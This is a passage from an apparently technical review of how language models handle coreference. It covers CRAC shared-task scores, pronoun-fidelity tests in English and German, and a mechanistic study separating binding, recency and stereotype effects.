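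In 2025 the organizers warned against concluding that language models were unsuited to the task. They wrote that CorPipe's developers had tuned it to this collection for years, while the language-model teams had had a few months. They also noted that the CorPipe systems followed each corpus's annotation rules much better than the other entries did.

Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau (2026), in *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026*, describe how the best language model of 2026 learned those rules. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 on all 27 datasets together, then continued training separately for each dataset because the datasets' guidelines conflict. In trials with a one-billion-parameter Gemma, marking mentions with long, explicit tags lowered the score from 48.2 to 45.3, while short tags raised it to 51.0. Tagging only the head word later added three points. The model and the texts were the same each time,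 so a low score on full coreference can reflect trouble writing out the answer as well as finding it.

Prompted models have to pick up the annotation rules from a few examples. For nearly every corpus, the Claude Haiku 4.5 entry used three examples from that corpus, each up to 500 words long. It found the head words of only 54% of the annotated mentions, while CorPipe found 87%. The previous year's Gemini entry could take up to 300,000 tokens of input, and its developers found that it improved as they added examples. The drop from 61.74 to 46.19 is weak evidence about progress in language models, because the two entries used different models and prompts and five of the 2026 datasets were new.

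In 2025, a language model beat every trained resolver on two corpora. The more surprising result was on Ancient Hebrew, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 and CorPipe scored 69.8. The organizers could not explain it. The Hebrew corpus is small, so it provides little data for training a resolver, and a large language model was probably trained on the Hebrew Bible and many translations of it.

The organizers also criticized Winograd-style tests for presenting too narrow a view of coreference. But the shared tasks mix every kind of mention, so, like the CoNLL score on OntoNotes, they can't show how well a system resolves pronouns that need knowledge.

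### One sentence about somebody else

Language models have their own shortcut, which is to repeat the most recent pronoun. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, using short invented texts. In one, an accountant has eaten a big meal, "so her stomach was full", and someone later asks the accountant about ___ charges for preparing tax returns. The blank should be "her" because the text has already used that pronoun for the accountant, so filling it requires no knowledge of accountants or taxes.

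The researchers then insert a sentence about another person in between, such as a taxpayer who needed coffee because "their" day had started very early. The right word is still "her". Repeating the most recent pronoun, which is a shortcut by the definition used here, is always right without the extra sentence and always wrong with it, because the second person always has a different pronoun.

"Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs" (2024) tested whether 37 versions of language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 2, could reuse the pronoun a text had already given for a person. The largest had 70 billion parameters. For most models, the answer was whichever of four pronouns ("he", "she", "they" or the newer "xe") made the text most probable. Adding one sentence about another person with a different pronoun lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Two people who filled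 in 600 such texts were right 99.8% of the time. Even without the added sentence, models did best with "he", worse with "she", and worse still with "they" and "xe".

*GRUFF* (2026) repeats the experiment in German and reports that one extra sentence still has a large effect, even though German should be easier because its nouns and articles also carry gender. In the great majority of errors, the model repeated the other person's pronoun.

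### Binding, recency and stereotype

A wrong pronoun does not reveal which rule produced it. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, therefore looked inside ten models of four families, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. One of their texts introduces a technician as "they" and then mentions a customer as "she". Finally the technician says that ___ had completed the repair. Three mechanisms would give three different answers:

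- **Binding** connects the technician with the pronoun used earlier and gives "they", the right answer.
- **Recency** repeats the latest pronoun and gives "she".
- **Stereotype** uses the usual gender of technicians and gives "he".

To find out whether a model contains such a mechanism, the researchers ran the model on two texts and copied part of its internal state from one run into the other. A training procedure searched for the part that changes the answer as expected if the model uses the mechanism. They tested six of the models this way and found such a part for each of the three mechanisms in every one. The parts for binding and stereotype overlapped, probably because both mechanisms connect a pronoun to an occupation. The part for recency was separate.

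They then combined the mechanisms in a formula that predicts a model's answer. Each pronoun gets a score, which is the sum of the weights of the mechanisms that favor it, and the scores become probabilities in the same way as in Durrett and Klein's resolver. Suppose the weights are 1.0 for binding, 2.0 for recency and 0.5 for stereotype. These numbers are invented:

| Pronoun | Favored by | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
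|---|---|---|---|---|
| they | Binding | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| she | Recency | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.63 |
| he | Stereotype | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.14 |

This model would answer "she", although a part of it favors the right answer.

Trinley and colleagues report that the three mechanisms together account for 91% to 99.5% of the models' behavior. These figures are similarities between the predicted and actual probabilities, where 1 means that they are identical. They are weaker evidence than they seem, because simpler formulas did nearly as well. The stereotype term alone gave similarities between 0.87 and 0.99, and removing binding often made no difference and sometimes improved the fit. The researchers conclude that models rely mostly on recency and stereotype, but because the scores are so close together, exactly how much each mechanism contributes is uncertain.

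Disabling parts of a model gives more direct evidence. *Attention heads* are small components that copy information from earlier words. In the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, disabling a single head that helped to copy the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. The model had the right pronoun available, but the copying had overridden it. This test used only 50 texts, and in most of the other models, disabling heads identified in the same way lowered accuracy.

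An irrelevant pronoun also affects a model when there is no right answer. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) took the corrected Winogender sentences and asked models to choose "he" or "she" for a person whose gender the text doesn't reveal, such as a mechanic. Given the sentences alone, the models tended to follow stereotypes about men's and women's roles. When an added sentence came first and used "he" or "she" for the other person, such as the mechanic's customer, the link with stereotypes weakened or disappeared, and the other person's pronoun became the best predictor of the model's choice. In 19% to 52% of the pairs of sentences, depending on the model, simple repetition couldn't explain the effect.

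These experiments suggest one reason a language model might do better on schemas than on ordinary text. A schema usually has a single pronoun, while a news report or a novel has many, which refer to different people and compete with each other. The evidence is indirect, because choosing a pronoun for a known person is the reverse of finding the person a pronoun refers to, and none of these studies tested whether the same heads cause errors on OntoNotes or PreCo.

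### Which models the tests cover

The newest models have taken the schema-style tests and little else. The table lists the most recent language models in each kind of study:

| Test | Most recent language models tested |
|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 |
| Attested pronouns, two candidates | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, OLMo, Mistral-NeMo |
| Full coreference, prompted | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
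| Full coreference, fine-tuned | Gemma 3, Qwen 3 |
| Pronoun reuse, mechanisms | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 |
| Pronoun choice after an irrelevant sentence | GPT OSS 20B and other open models |

The second row matters most for the challenge-set assumption, but its models date from 2024. Porada and Cheung expected larger models to do better on attested pronouns and thought other prompts might help. Llama 3.1 70B also did much worse than later models on schema-style questions. It scored 80% on the WinoGrande pronouns, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 later reached about 94% on the full test. A current model may well beat Maverick on OntoGUM and PreCo, which would remove this example of a reversal, but a high score on the schemas still wouldn't have been enough to predict that result.

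The largest gap in the evidence concerns models trained to reason step by step before answering. Trinley and colleagues left them out because they make different patterns of mistakes, and cite a 2026 paper by Gautam which found that training in formal reasoning improves the handling of pronouns. The tendency to repeat the latest pronoun may therefore be limited to models that answer immediately.
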